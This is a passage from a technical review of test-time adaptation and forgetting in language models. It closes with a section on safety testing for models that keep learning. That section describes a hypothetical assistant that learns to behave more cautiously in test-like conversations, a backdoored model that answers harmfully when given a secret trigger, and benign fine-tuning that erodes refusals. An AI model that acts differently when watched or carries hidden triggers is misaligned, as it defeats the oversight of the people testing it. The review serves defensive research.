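One way to reduce computation is to discard weak self-edits before training on them. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) rank self-edits by the gradient each would produce, then fine-tune only on the highest-ranked ones and a few random ones. *INFUSER* (2026) describes a related idea, in which a model writes practice questions and receives a reward set by a gradient-based estimate of how useful they would be for training.

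Another approach replaces fine-tuning on each document with a hypernetwork, a separate network that generates the weight update. In *Doc-to-LoRA* (2026), the hypernetwork reads a document and outputs a LoRA. *Encode Once, Answer Many* (2026) trains a hypernetwork so that the model, using the LoRA instead of the text, imitates the same model reading the text. *vSFT* (2026) uses hypernetworks to update an agent's weights in response to a supervisor's conversational comments. These methods shift most of the computation to training the hypernetwork, which a developer does once.

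### Agentic-TTT: deciding when to train

A deployed model also receives many questions for which SEAL is unsuitable. A mathematics problem, for example, contains few facts worth storing. Lu and Kankanhalli (2026), in *Agentic-TTT*, trained a model to decide whether to adapt at all, and if so, how. For each question, it can take up to six actions of four kinds:

- Assign saves the question, and any material that comes with it, in a pool of similar ones.
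- Adapt runs a test-time training method on a pool and stores the result as a LoRA, which the researchers call a skill.
- Load activates a skill from an earlier question.
- Generate produces the final answer.

The model can choose from five training methods: SEAL; TTRL; Akyürek and colleagues' training on worked examples; TLM, which trains directly on the input text; and PoT, which repeatedly drafts a solution, checks it and learns from the result. In their version of SEAL, Lu and Kankanhalli have the model write five self-edits and train on them, but they describe no outer loop to improve the self-edits.

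The base model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, stays frozen. A separate LoRA holds the decision-making policy, and the program switches it off before the model writes its final answer. Each skill is also separate, so learning a new one doesn't overwrite the others, which avoids the kind of forgetting seen in SEAL. But only one skill can be active at a time, so a question that depends on two documents can't use a separate skill for each.

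Training began with SFT. The researchers gave the model hints about the right action, kept the cases where it followed them, and removed the hints from the training data. Reinforcement learning then used the reward

$$R = \Delta U - \lambda\,\Delta C - \text{penalty for invalid actions}$$

where ΔU is the improvement in the answer's score over the frozen model's, ΔC is the extra computation, and λ sets the price of computation.

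The test was a stream of 176 questions in eight domains, with no skills stored at the start. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the frozen model, in percentage points.

| Domain | Questions | Always SEAL | Always TTRL | Always TLM | Agentic-TTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 19 | −36.8 | +10.5 | 0.0 | +17.5 |
| Logic games | 30 | 0.0 | +23.3 | 0.0 | +36.7 |
| Short passages | 25 | +42.7 | +4.0 | 0.0 | +34.7 |
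| Books | 10 | +10.0 | 0.0 | +76.7 | +13.3 |
| All eight domains | 176 | −0.8 | +7.9 | +0.4 | +25.4 |

Agentic-TTT raised overall accuracy from 25.6% to 51.0%. SFT alone reached 37.5%, so reinforcement learning supplied more than half of the gain. A baseline that chose the method used for the most similar training questions reached 34.7%. Over three runs, the system corrected 141 wrong answers and made seven right answers wrong. It used already stored skills to answer 100 questions, which helped in 61 cases and hurt in one.

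The policy still made some poor choices. It gained little on books, where always using TLM would have worked far better. With a Llama model in place of Qwen, overall accuracy rose by 13.6 points, but accuracy on mathematics fell by 10.5. Penalising computation made the policy more selective. Moderate penalties cut the computation used for adaptation by about 30% and slightly improved average accuracy, which suggests that the policy had trained too often without a penalty.

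The gain would probably be much smaller in ordinary use. Lu and Kankanhalli chose questions for which adaptation tends to help, and it helped on about 65% of their benchmark. In the full MATH-500 set, only 7% of questions met their criterion for a large gain from PoT. A policy trained on this mixture could also adapt too often on other questions, and a deployed system usually has no reference answer to check against.

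Reinforcement learning also didn't teach the policy to plan ahead. The reward depended only on the current question, and actions prescribed by the researchers built up the pools and skills between questions. Any tendency to save material for later therefore came mainly from the SFT demonstrations. To learn this from experience, the policy would need to be rewarded for storing a skill that became useful many questions later.

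## Forgetting: how the methods compare on the same sequence of tasks

Fine-tuning a language model on one task after another usually makes it worse at things the new tasks don't cover. In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) trained several models on five writing tasks in turn, from simplifying text to composing headlines, and tested their general knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension before and after. The models included BLOOMZ and Alpaca, versions of BLOOM and LLaMA that already had broad instruction tuning.

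| Model | Knowledge | Reasoning | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 7.1 billion weights | 29.4 → 24.8 | 52.8 → 47.8 | 38.3 → 31.6 |
| BLOOMZ, 7.1 billion | 33.1 → 25.6 | 59.2 → 49.2 | 48.8 → 33.1 |
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 37.3 → 24.1 | 58.7 → 40.4 | 41.4 → 27.6 |
| Alpaca, 7 billion | 39.3 → 29.9 | 60.1 → 53.7 | 44.5 → 37.6 |

The knowledge questions have four options, so a score of 25 is no better than guessing. Luo and colleagues conclude that earlier instruction tuning reduces forgetting, but this is true only of Alpaca. The instruction-tuned BLOOMZ lost more than BLOOM, though it still finished with a slightly higher score.

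The TRACE benchmark uses eight harder tasks with 5,000 examples each. After training on all of them, a 13-billion-weight Llama 2 chat model's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 28.8% to 2% (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *TRACE*). Two of the eight tasks were arithmetic datasets whose answers were bare numbers, so the model may have learned to stop showing its working. Adding written reasoning to the training answers did preserve more of the original abilities.

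### Lost knowledge and hidden knowledge

A model can fail a test and still have the knowledge it needs. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents evidence for this. The researchers pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 fictional people, taught it to answer questions about them, then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps.

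They then briefly retrained the model on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This brought accuracy back to about 96%, even for the model at the end of the new training. The retraining data didn't include the test answers, so the model must have kept them.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how facts can become hidden. In a simplified model of memory, the internal state h for each old fact moves during training at a rate of roughly

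$$\frac{dh_{\text{old}}}{dt} \approx -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_{\text{new}}$$

where δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts and α is how much the facts' representations have in common. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so they all shift together, towards the kinds of answer that the new facts have. The model can no longer read them out correctly, but the differences between them survive.

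Once the model has learned the new facts, its normalisation layers reduce the shift, and the model recovers some of the old facts without retraining. Smaller changes specific to each fact keep accumulating and cause the permanent loss. When the new answers were as varied as the old ones, the loss was slow and lasting, without a sudden collapse.

### Eight methods under one protocol

Most experiments on forgetting compare only a few methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, from July 2026, ran eight on the same sequences of tasks, starting from Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode off:

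- GEPA repeatedly rewrites the system prompt in response to failures, and ACE maintains a playbook of advice in the prompt.
- SFT trains on example answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) trains the model to match a teacher, here its own version from the previous stage.
- GRPO learns from rewards, and SDPO from pairs of the model's own better and worse answers.
- Cartridges condenses documents into a small trained component that the model reads before the prompt. In-Place TTT resets its weight changes before each new input.

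After each stage, the researchers tested the model on every stage. If R_{i,j} is accuracy on task j after stage i, and there are K stages, backward transfer is

$$\text{BWT} = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\big(R_{K,k}-R_{k,k}\big)$$

A task that scores 70% just after its own stage and 55% at the end contributes −15 points to backward transfer. Forward transfer measures how much earlier stages help with tasks the model has not yet trained on.

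In the first test, the model learned three different tasks in turn: calling software tools, answering financial questions and answering biology questions, with 500 examples of each. Two other tests used data that changed over time. In one, the model had to learn facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia without forgetting those that had not. In the other, it predicted from companies' annual filings whether their shares would rise or fall over the next 30 days, training on one year at a time from 2015 to 2020.

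| Method | New domains | Changed facts | Annual filings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | Gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it | Largest gain, but unchanged facts got worse | Worse on future years |
| ACE | Similar, slightly more stable | Similar, but smaller | Better on past years, worse on future ones |
| SFT | At least one task ended below its starting score | No clear effect | Near chance |
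| SDFT | All three tasks ended at or above their starting scores | No clear effect | Up to about 62% on future years |
| GRPO | At least one task ended below its starting score | Improved, with unchanged facts steady | Worse on past and future years |
| SDPO | Finance and biology improved, tool use fell | Improved, with unchanged facts slightly worse | Held up on future years |
| Cartridges | Flat or falling | Little effect | Steady at 55–58% |
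| In-Place TTT | Flat or falling | Little effect | 47% on average |

The changed-facts rows for SFT, SDFT, GRPO and SDPO come from a cleaned-up version of the test. In the original version, SDFT's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. The researchers then removed edits that only changed formatting, along with other unclear cases, and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers. The drop disappeared, so noisy data and scoring probably caused more of it than self-distillation did. GRPO and SDPO both reached about 0.22 on the last set of changed facts, compared with 0.17 for the untrained model.

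These scores are less informative about SFT. Each stage had only about 16 gradient steps, and SFT's learning rate was between a third and a tenth of SDFT's because SFT collapsed at higher rates. The test also lists 500 changed facts for training and 50 for validation. If the two sets don't overlap, training on the 500 could hardly teach a model the other 50.

The results for filings are also uncertain. There were 50 test filings per year, so when only one future year remained, a score of 62% meant 31 correct predictions. Guessing on 50 filings has a standard error of about seven percentage points. In the domain test, answers in the wrong format scored zero, so some of the apparent forgetting may have been a failure to keep using the right format.

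With those cautions, self-distillation looks like the best choice when a model must learn new domains or a slow trend. GRPO did better on replaced facts, where a program can check each answer against the new fact. It did badly on filings, where a share price may rise for unrelated reasons, so the reward often reinforced a bad prediction.

### RL's Razor: forgetting and distance from the starting model

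Reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than SFT, although GRPO caused some in the domain test. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a 3-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO with no KL penalty, and tried dozens of settings. As accuracy on the new task rose, the GRPO models' scores on six unrelated benchmarks hardly changed, whereas the SFT models' scores fell.

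The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model π₀ and the trained model π, measured on prompts from the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi) = \sum_y \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

In a small image experiment, a curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved explained between 34% and 58%. For the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

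Two models can reach the same accuracy on a task after moving very different distances from their starting points. Suppose a model can answer a question about the capital of France in two correct ways, one shorter than the other, or give a wrong answer, and every SFT example uses the shorter correct answer.

| Answer | Starting model | After ideal reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
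| "The capital is Paris" | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.05 |
| "Paris" | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.85 |
| A wrong answer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 90% | 90% |
| KL divergence from the start | 0 | 0.51 | 1.42 |

Both correct answers earn the same reward, so reinforcement learning doesn't push the model to change its four-to-one preference between them. SFT reverses that preference and moves the model almost three times as far, with no gain in accuracy.

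Sampling from the model keeps the distance small. If a program samples answers from the model and discards the wrong ones, the remaining answers follow the always-correct distribution closest to the model's own. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward converges to the fully accurate policy closest to the original model.

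Their other experiments suggest that the data matters more than the algorithm. Training only on the model's own correct answers caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while training on both good and bad answers from outside sources caused about as much as SFT. In the image experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise the KL divergence caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

### Results that don't fit

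InstructGPT doesn't fit either part of this account well, because RLHF lowered its reading comprehension further than SFT had, and a stronger KL penalty didn't help. This doesn't refute the account, since the penalty used the KL divergence in the opposite direction and the reward came from a learned model instead of a right-or-wrong check. But it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't always prevent forgetting.

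More recent experiments also give reason to doubt that distance is the whole explanation. In *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two models had drifted almost equally far, but the SFT model retained 83% of its earlier performance and the one trained on its own outputs retained 95%. This study used a different measure of distance and a small set-up. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) challenges the explanation more directly, because its reinforcement learning model retained more than its SFT model despite a larger KL divergence.

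*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead attributes forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something different from the training example. Leaving these tokens out of the loss nearly eliminated forgetting. The two explanations may overlap, since reversing a confident prediction also changes the model a lot.

The source of the training examples also affects forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that SFT on answers from a large Qwen model caused much broader forgetting in a Gemma model than in a smaller Qwen model. The smaller Qwen model also beat its counterparts trained with reinforcement learning on a set of hard science questions. These results fit the distance account if a related teacher writes answers closer to those the student would have given.

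Reinforcement learning can also cause forgetting within a single task. In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026), a model trained on mathematics kept improving on some problems while getting worse at others from the same training set, and the share of problems it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell. The result can be much better over a sequence of tasks. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) used GRPO to train a 4-billion-weight model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming in turn. The model's average score across ten tests rose at every stage, from 61.6 to 69.9, and its score on competition mathematics kept rising after the mathematics stage ended.

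### On-policy learning from demonstrations

Many tasks have good examples but no reliable reward. For these, on-policy distillation can use a teacher model in place of the reward. The student generates an answer and the teacher computes the probabilities it would have given each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes.

In self-distillation, the teacher is the same model with extra help. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, put a demonstration c in the teacher's prompt and leave it out of the student's. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which amounts to giving token t the reward

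$$r_t = \log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,c,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})}$$

If the demonstration raises a token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward is about 1.1. If it lowers the probability from 0.3 to 0.1, the reward is −1.1.

On a tool-use task, the model was right 42% of the time without a demonstration in its prompt and 100% of the time with one. With the demonstration, it was also closer to the original model than a model that had learned the task through SFT (a KL divergence of 0.68, compared with 1.26). When a single model learned chemistry, tool use and medicine in sequence, it kept its earlier skills with self-distillation, but with SFT it lost much of each skill when training on the next began.

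The researchers also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid in 2025, depend on the new facts without naming them.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token training on the articles | 9 | 7 |
| SFT on questions and answers | 80 | 80 |
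| Self-distillation | 89 | 98 |
| The right article in the prompt | 91 | 100 |

This result is far better than SDFT's on the Wikipedia changes. Two differences between the tasks could explain the gap. The disasters were new to the model, so it had no old answer to replace, and the training set had many questions about each article.

Self-distillation took about four times as long as SFT. It also depends on how well the model learns from a demonstration in its prompt. With 3 billion weights it did worse than SFT on chemistry, but four points better with 7 billion and seven points better with 14 billion. It struggled to turn a model that answers directly into one that reasons at length, because the teacher is only a version of the student with slightly more information. *Finetuning with Sampling* (2026) instead uses sampling to make the demonstrations more like the model's own output before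 ordinary SFT.

### When changing the prompt is enough

The last row of the table is the strongest argument for leaving the weights unchanged. A developer who can reliably find the right article can put it in the prompt without risking the model's other knowledge. In this experiment, though, the search always returned the right article, which a real system can't guarantee.

GEPA's forgetting was partly a result of the test, which carried one prompt over from tool use to finance to biology, so edits for a new task could displace advice about an old one. A developer could instead keep a separate prompt for each domain and return to the finance prompt for finance questions, but this is only practical if the system can classify questions by domain.

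Written advice can also help with long tasks. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, an agent had to complete chains of actions in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. An ACE playbook raised a 32-billion-weight model's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. An 8-billion-weight model went from zero to 40% after SFT on a stronger agent's successful attempts. The smaller model apparently needed training to do any of these tasks.

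Adaptation can also change the program around the model. In *Harness Learning Enables Generalizable Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one model to rewrite the code that organises another model's calls and tools. On 21 unfamiliar families of reasoning task, the average score after a single rewrite was 0.62, compared with 0.32 for rewrites by the same model before this training. Neither model's weights changed during the test.

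Prompting is less useful when the model lacks the skill or when the evidence is spread over thousands of weak examples. For four of the five models in the TRACE tests, six worked examples in the prompt gave lower average scores than full fine-tuning, even after the fine-tuned models had forgotten some of what they learned.

### Fast prompts and slow weights

*Learning, Fast and Slow* (Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues, 2026) combines changes to the prompt and the weights. The method alternates between GEPA, which revises a set of four or eight prompts, and six steps of reinforcement learning on the weights. During those steps, the model attempts each problem with every prompt, and training compares all the attempts as one group. The paper calls the prompts "fast weights", although they are text. The method is meant to keep task-specific instructions in the prompts so that the weights need to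 change less.

In one test, HoVer-hard, a model has to check claims against several documents. The combined method needed a third as many steps to match the best accuracy of reinforcement learning alone. Curves fitted to the results level off at 25.0% for the combined method and 17.3% for reinforcement learning, but these ceilings are extrapolations. The combined method also had written feedback from another model, which ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't use.

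Across several tasks, the combined method reached the same reward as reinforcement learning alone with up to 70% less KL divergence from the original model. Scores on unrelated tests were about the same for both methods. The main benefit of the combined method was that the model could still learn the next task. When a model trained on mathematics with reinforcement learning alone was then trained on HoVer-hard, its score fell to about 0% and stayed there. A model trained on mathematics with the combined method learned HoVer-hard almost as well as the original model did.

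A run that changed task every 200 steps showed the same difference. When the task changed from HoVer to predicting the output of programs, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy from 18.5% to a peak of 21.1%, whereas the combined method reached 39.8%. A model can therefore lose its ability to learn new tasks as well as what it has already learned, and testing it only on old tasks would not reveal the loss of that ability.

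### Comparing the remedies

Replay mixes some old data into the new training data. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows why this works in a simple model with one old behaviour and one new one. The optimum for SFT on new data alone gives the old behaviour zero probability, but if a fraction λ of the data is old, that probability is λ.

Wang and colleagues compared replay with other approaches on TRACE. The table gives the average score on all eight tasks at the end of the sequence, with backward transfer in brackets.

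| Model | Full fine-tuning | One LoRA throughout | 10% replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | 48.7 (−8.3) | 12.7 (−45.7) | 55.5 (+2.6) |
| Vicuna, 13 billion | 51.7 (−5.9) | 31.6 (−28.4) | 56.9 (+0.6) |
| Baichuan 2, 7 billion | 43.4 (−15.4) | 43.8 (−9.0) | 51.7 (+1.1) |

Replay gave the best result for every model. Mixing in earlier data also helped retention in the unified training experiments. However, Chen and colleagues point out that storing old data takes space and can conflict with privacy rules, and the developer of an open model may never have released it.

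A KL penalty needs no old data, only a copy of the old model. But it penalises changes that the new task requires, as the unified training experiments showed, so it is safest as a supplement to replay.

Other limits on updates can fail to prevent forgetting even when every update satisfies them. *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget* (2026) tested updates that had to avoid directions likely to interfere with earlier learning. All 8,192 updates met the requirement, but a Mistral model kept only about 4% of the answers it had learned. In the biography experiments, freezing the lowest layers raised accuracy on old tasks from 11% to 44%, while the other methods that stored no old data reached at most 22%.

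Training a small adapter leaves the original weights unchanged, but later tasks can still overwrite what the adapter learned from earlier ones. In TRACE, a single LoRA trained on all eight tasks in turn forgot them badly in two of the three cases above, although it harmed the models' general abilities less than full fine-tuning did. Training a separate LoRA for each task, as in Agentic-TTT, avoids this, but the system then has to choose the right one, and what it learns on one task can't help with the others.

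Discarding the update after each input prevents forgetting, but it also prevents lasting learning, which is why In-Place TTT could not pick up the trend in the filings. Image classifiers that reset only occasionally keep some of the benefit between resets. A language model that needs to remember a changed fact next month has to keep the update, and forgetting becomes a problem again, as it did with SEAL.

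## Safety testing when the weights keep changing

Language models learn to refuse harmful requests during post-training, so later training can weaken their refusals, as it can their arithmetic. Developers and government institutes test models for dangerous abilities and unsafe behaviour before release. The results remain useful after release because users get the same checkpoint the testers examined.

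The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes this practice as four steps: train, freeze, evaluate and deploy. A model that learns from its users is never frozen, so the test results gradually stop describing the model people are using. Transformer quotes the computer scientist Yejin Choi as saying that earlier safety tests "may not be valid anymore" for such models.

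### The CodeBot example

The Initiative illustrates its argument with an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Before release, testers find that it refuses to write malware, gives only limited help with exploiting known vulnerabilities and writes secure code by default. Once in use, it updates its weights when users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Over six months, it could change in three ways:

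- It gets better at exploiting vulnerabilities, because security researchers discuss them with it for legitimate reasons.
- It refuses less often, because users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason.
- It comes to recognise test-like conversations and behaves more cautiously in them than in ordinary use.

The essay offers no experiments, and the three scenarios aren't equally likely. The loss of refusals is the most convincing. Suppose 99 of every 100 people who object to a refusal are honest professionals and one intends harm. All 100, including the one who intends harm, are happier if CodeBot complies, so a reward based on user satisfaction favours complying every time.

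CodeBot could learn dangerous new techniques from next-token training on users' messages, whereas rewarding it for accepted suggestions mostly strengthens abilities it already has.

The third scenario needs a training signal that distinguishes tests from ordinary use. CodeBot gets no such direct signal if the developer keeps test conversations out of the training data. Keeping them out matters for the obvious remedy, continuous testing, because a model that learns from its tests may learn to pass them instead of becoming safer, as the Initiative points out.

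### Which methods break the assumption

CodeBot closely resembles Cursor's Composer, but Cursor tests each Composer checkpoint before releasing it. Composer's short cycle brings these tests closer together, but the weights are still frozen for each one.

| Method | What users get | What a test before release covers |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, or RLHF before release | The tested checkpoint, often for months | The model in use |
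| RLHF on live users, in rounds | A tested checkpoint, for hours or days | The model in use, if the tests fit into the cycle |
| Test-time training with resets | The tested checkpoint plus a temporary change | Only the starting point, unless the testers run the updates too |
| Test-time adaptation that keeps its changes | Weights that nobody has tested | A starting point that the model moves away from |

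If the weights reset after each session, testers can let the model adapt to each test input before it answers. The results should hold for similar inputs because every session starts from the same weights. If changes persist, the order of the inputs also matters. Even with only ten kinds of update, there are 10²⁰ possible sequences of 20 updates, far too many to test.

A fixed checkpoint doesn't guarantee safety either. OpenAI tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update before releasing it, but had no test for sycophancy. A frozen model can also behave differently when its prompt, memory or tools change. The Initiative considers those changes easier to fix than changes to the weights, because a developer can delete a harmful document but can't reliably remove one harmful pattern from a model's weights.

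### Harmless data can weaken refusals

The argument matters in practice only if ordinary updates noticeably affect safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, found early evidence that they do. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, and Llama 2 Chat with Meta's recommended settings, for one pass over popular datasets of ordinary instructions and answers.

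The researchers then gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5. The table shows the percentage that received a 5. The system prompt was the same before and after each round of training, so it can't explain the differences.

| Model | Training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
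| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 Chat, 7 billion weights | LLaVA-Instruct (questions about pictures) | 0.0 | 18.8 |

In the first row, the number of very harmful answers rose from 18 to 105. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes over the data did not always. Refusals weakened most for requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning. Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten their safety training, or that training them to be more helpful may have worked against it.

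*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) cites evidence that, among harmless training examples, those containing lists or mathematics reduce safety the most, and that training on long reasoning can reduce it more than ordinary fine-tuning does. This fits the earlier result that SFT on mathematical reasoning made a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The paper also reports that safety evaluations become less consistent after fine-tuning, so a single test run could be misleading.

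*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) tested three models that take audio input. Fine-tuning them on harmless recordings raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%. The researchers chose those recordings using a similarity measure, so the result is closer to a worst case than to the effect of typical data.

*Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, May 2026) reported that test-time training can also weaken a language model's refusals. As described earlier, TTRL can strengthen either refusal or compliance.

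Filtering harmful content out of the data is an incomplete defence. According to *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), as few as 100 harmless examples, which such a filter would not remove, can severely damage a model's safety. The paper instead tries to score each example's risk.

Another approach is to protect refusals in the same way as other abilities. Qi and colleagues added examples of refusals to the Alpaca data, a form of replay. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of very harmful answers was 31.8% without these examples, 21.8% with 250 of them, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, which is still about four times the rate before fine-tuning. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) adapts several methods from continual learning research to reduce the loss of refusals compared with ordinary SFT. Its experiments with Llama 2 and Mistral also show that harmful examples mixed into the training data make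 the problem worse, so a method has to work both with and without such examples.

### What each safeguard costs and misses

| Safeguard | Where it fits | Main cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing each checkpoint before release | SFT and RLHF, including live rounds | Time and computation for every version | Faults without a test; slow drift |
| Limiting which weights change | All three methods | Less ability to learn | Harmful changes in the weights that can still move |
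| Discarding updates after a session | Test-time adaptation | No lasting learning | Harm during the session |
| Monitoring behaviour in use | All three methods | Staff time and users' privacy | Rare harms, and faults that users like |
| Rolling back to an earlier version | Any method with saved weights | Storage, and the loss of good updates | Harm that has already happened |

A test gate that compares each checkpoint only with the previous one can let a model deteriorate gradually. Suppose each new version gives harmful answers to half a percentage point more requests than the last. In a test with 330 requests, that is one or two extra failures, which could easily be chance, so each version passes. After 19 versions, as many as Cursor could release in four days, the rate of harmful answers has risen by 9.5 points. Comparing each checkpoint with the original as well would reveal the drift.

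Tests are also less likely to catch deliberate sabotage. Qi and colleagues built a model that gave very harmful answers to 4.2% of requests in an ordinary audit, but to 63.3% when the requests included a secret trigger. This matters most for systems that learn from the public, because their developers have less control over who supplies the training data.

The Initiative suggests separating "stable" parts of a model, which would hold its safety behaviour, from "plastic" parts that learn. Nobody yet knows how to confine safety to particular weights, and freezing most of a network doesn't stop its behaviour from changing. Tent changed less than 1% of an image classifier's weights, and the classifier still collapsed on long streams of inputs.

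A developer could instead set a limit on how far the model's behaviour may move, and retest the model when it passes that limit. KL divergence from the starting model predicted lost abilities fairly well in the forgetting experiments, so it might make a useful trigger. But an average over ordinary prompts could hide a large change on a few dangerous ones. Guaranteeing in advance that the model will stay within the limit is harder still. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) know of no technique that can do this and doubt that one will appear soon.

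Monitoring could also cover the model's internal features. The Initiative argues that if researchers had identified 50 features responsible for refusals, a program could check them after every update and perhaps detect damage before the model's behaviour changed. This would take much less work than testing a huge range of prompts, but the tools aren't ready. One difficulty, as in Chopra's experiment, is that a dictionary of features built for the original model may fit the updated one poorly.

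Rollback is simple when everyone shares one model, as with GPT-4o, but harder when each user has private weights. If a million users each had 176 megabytes of them, as in the TTT-E2E example, backing up everyone's weights once would take 176 terabytes. The developer would also need logs of what each copy had learned to know which backup was safe.

For most products, the best starting point seems to be testing each shared checkpoint, keeping the old ones, and resetting the model after any learning during a session. A reset can't stop a temporary update from making the next answer unsafe, so a company still needs to test the model after such updates and check its outputs.

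### What updates make easier

A frozen model also keeps its faults until the next release. Qi and colleagues note that developers had already used updates to block many known ways around a model's safeguards. A company with a short training cycle can repair a newly discovered weakness in those safeguards within hours. It can do the same for an ordinary fault, as Cursor did when Composer began asking unnecessary questions.

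Lost refusals may also be easier to restore than they were to teach. If fine-tuning hides refusals as it hid old facts in the biography experiments, a short round of safety training could bring many of them back. The results with added refusals are less encouraging, although the model in those experiments was also learning the new material.

When a LoRA adapter is kept separate from the base weights, a developer can run the same tests with it switched on and off, attribute any difference to it, and remove it to recover the original weights exactly. However, inspecting the adapter still mostly means testing its effects. The benefit also shrinks if a system combines many adapters, since two that are safe separately may not be safe together.

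### How EU law treats a changed model

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models. As a rough test, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a model as general-purpose if it can generate language, or make images or video from text, and its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and its provider must also assess and reduce serious dangers. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission gained the power to impose fines on 2 August 2026.

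If a provider trains its own model further, the Commission treats the result as the same model, even after release. The provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model has systemic risk, keep assessing the dangers. The Initiative says that current frameworks, including the AI Act, assume a line between development and deployment, but for the largest models the duty to keep assessing dangers already applies during both.

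Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training computation. For a model that took 6 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold would be 2 × 10²⁵. A company that exceeds it has to document only its own changes and data, but if the original model posed systemic risk, the company also takes on the duties that apply to systemic-risk models.

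Few companies will reach this threshold, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* presents that as an advantage for developers. But the amount of computation is a poor measure of how much a model's safety has changed. Turning GPT-3 into InstructGPT took less than 2% as much computation as pretraining, and Qi and colleagues weakened refusals with a single pass over ordinary data. A company could therefore undo much of a model's safety training without becoming its provider, though it may have other duties for the product it builds.

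Pacchiardi and colleagues, writing for the Commission's research centre, propose comparing behaviour directly, using either scores for different abilities or answers to individual questions. They leave policymakers to set the threshold. It can also be unclear who modified a model when a customer supplies the data and the original provider runs the training. The Commission decides such cases individually and says control of the weights may be an important factor. CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* describes newer guidance that likewise considers operational control.

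The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives providers of models with systemic risk a more detailed procedure. They run lighter tests at chosen trigger points, such as a set time or amount of training, and monitor the model after release. If a deliberate change materially undermines the case that the risks are acceptable, they must complete a full assessment before releasing it. They also update reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions.

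That procedure suits occasional large updates better than a stream of small ones. A company that produces a checkpoint every five hours could release about 876 versions in six months. Each change might be too small to require a full assessment, even if the combined changes are large enough to require one. The lighter tests could catch this if the company measures the total change since its last full assessment.

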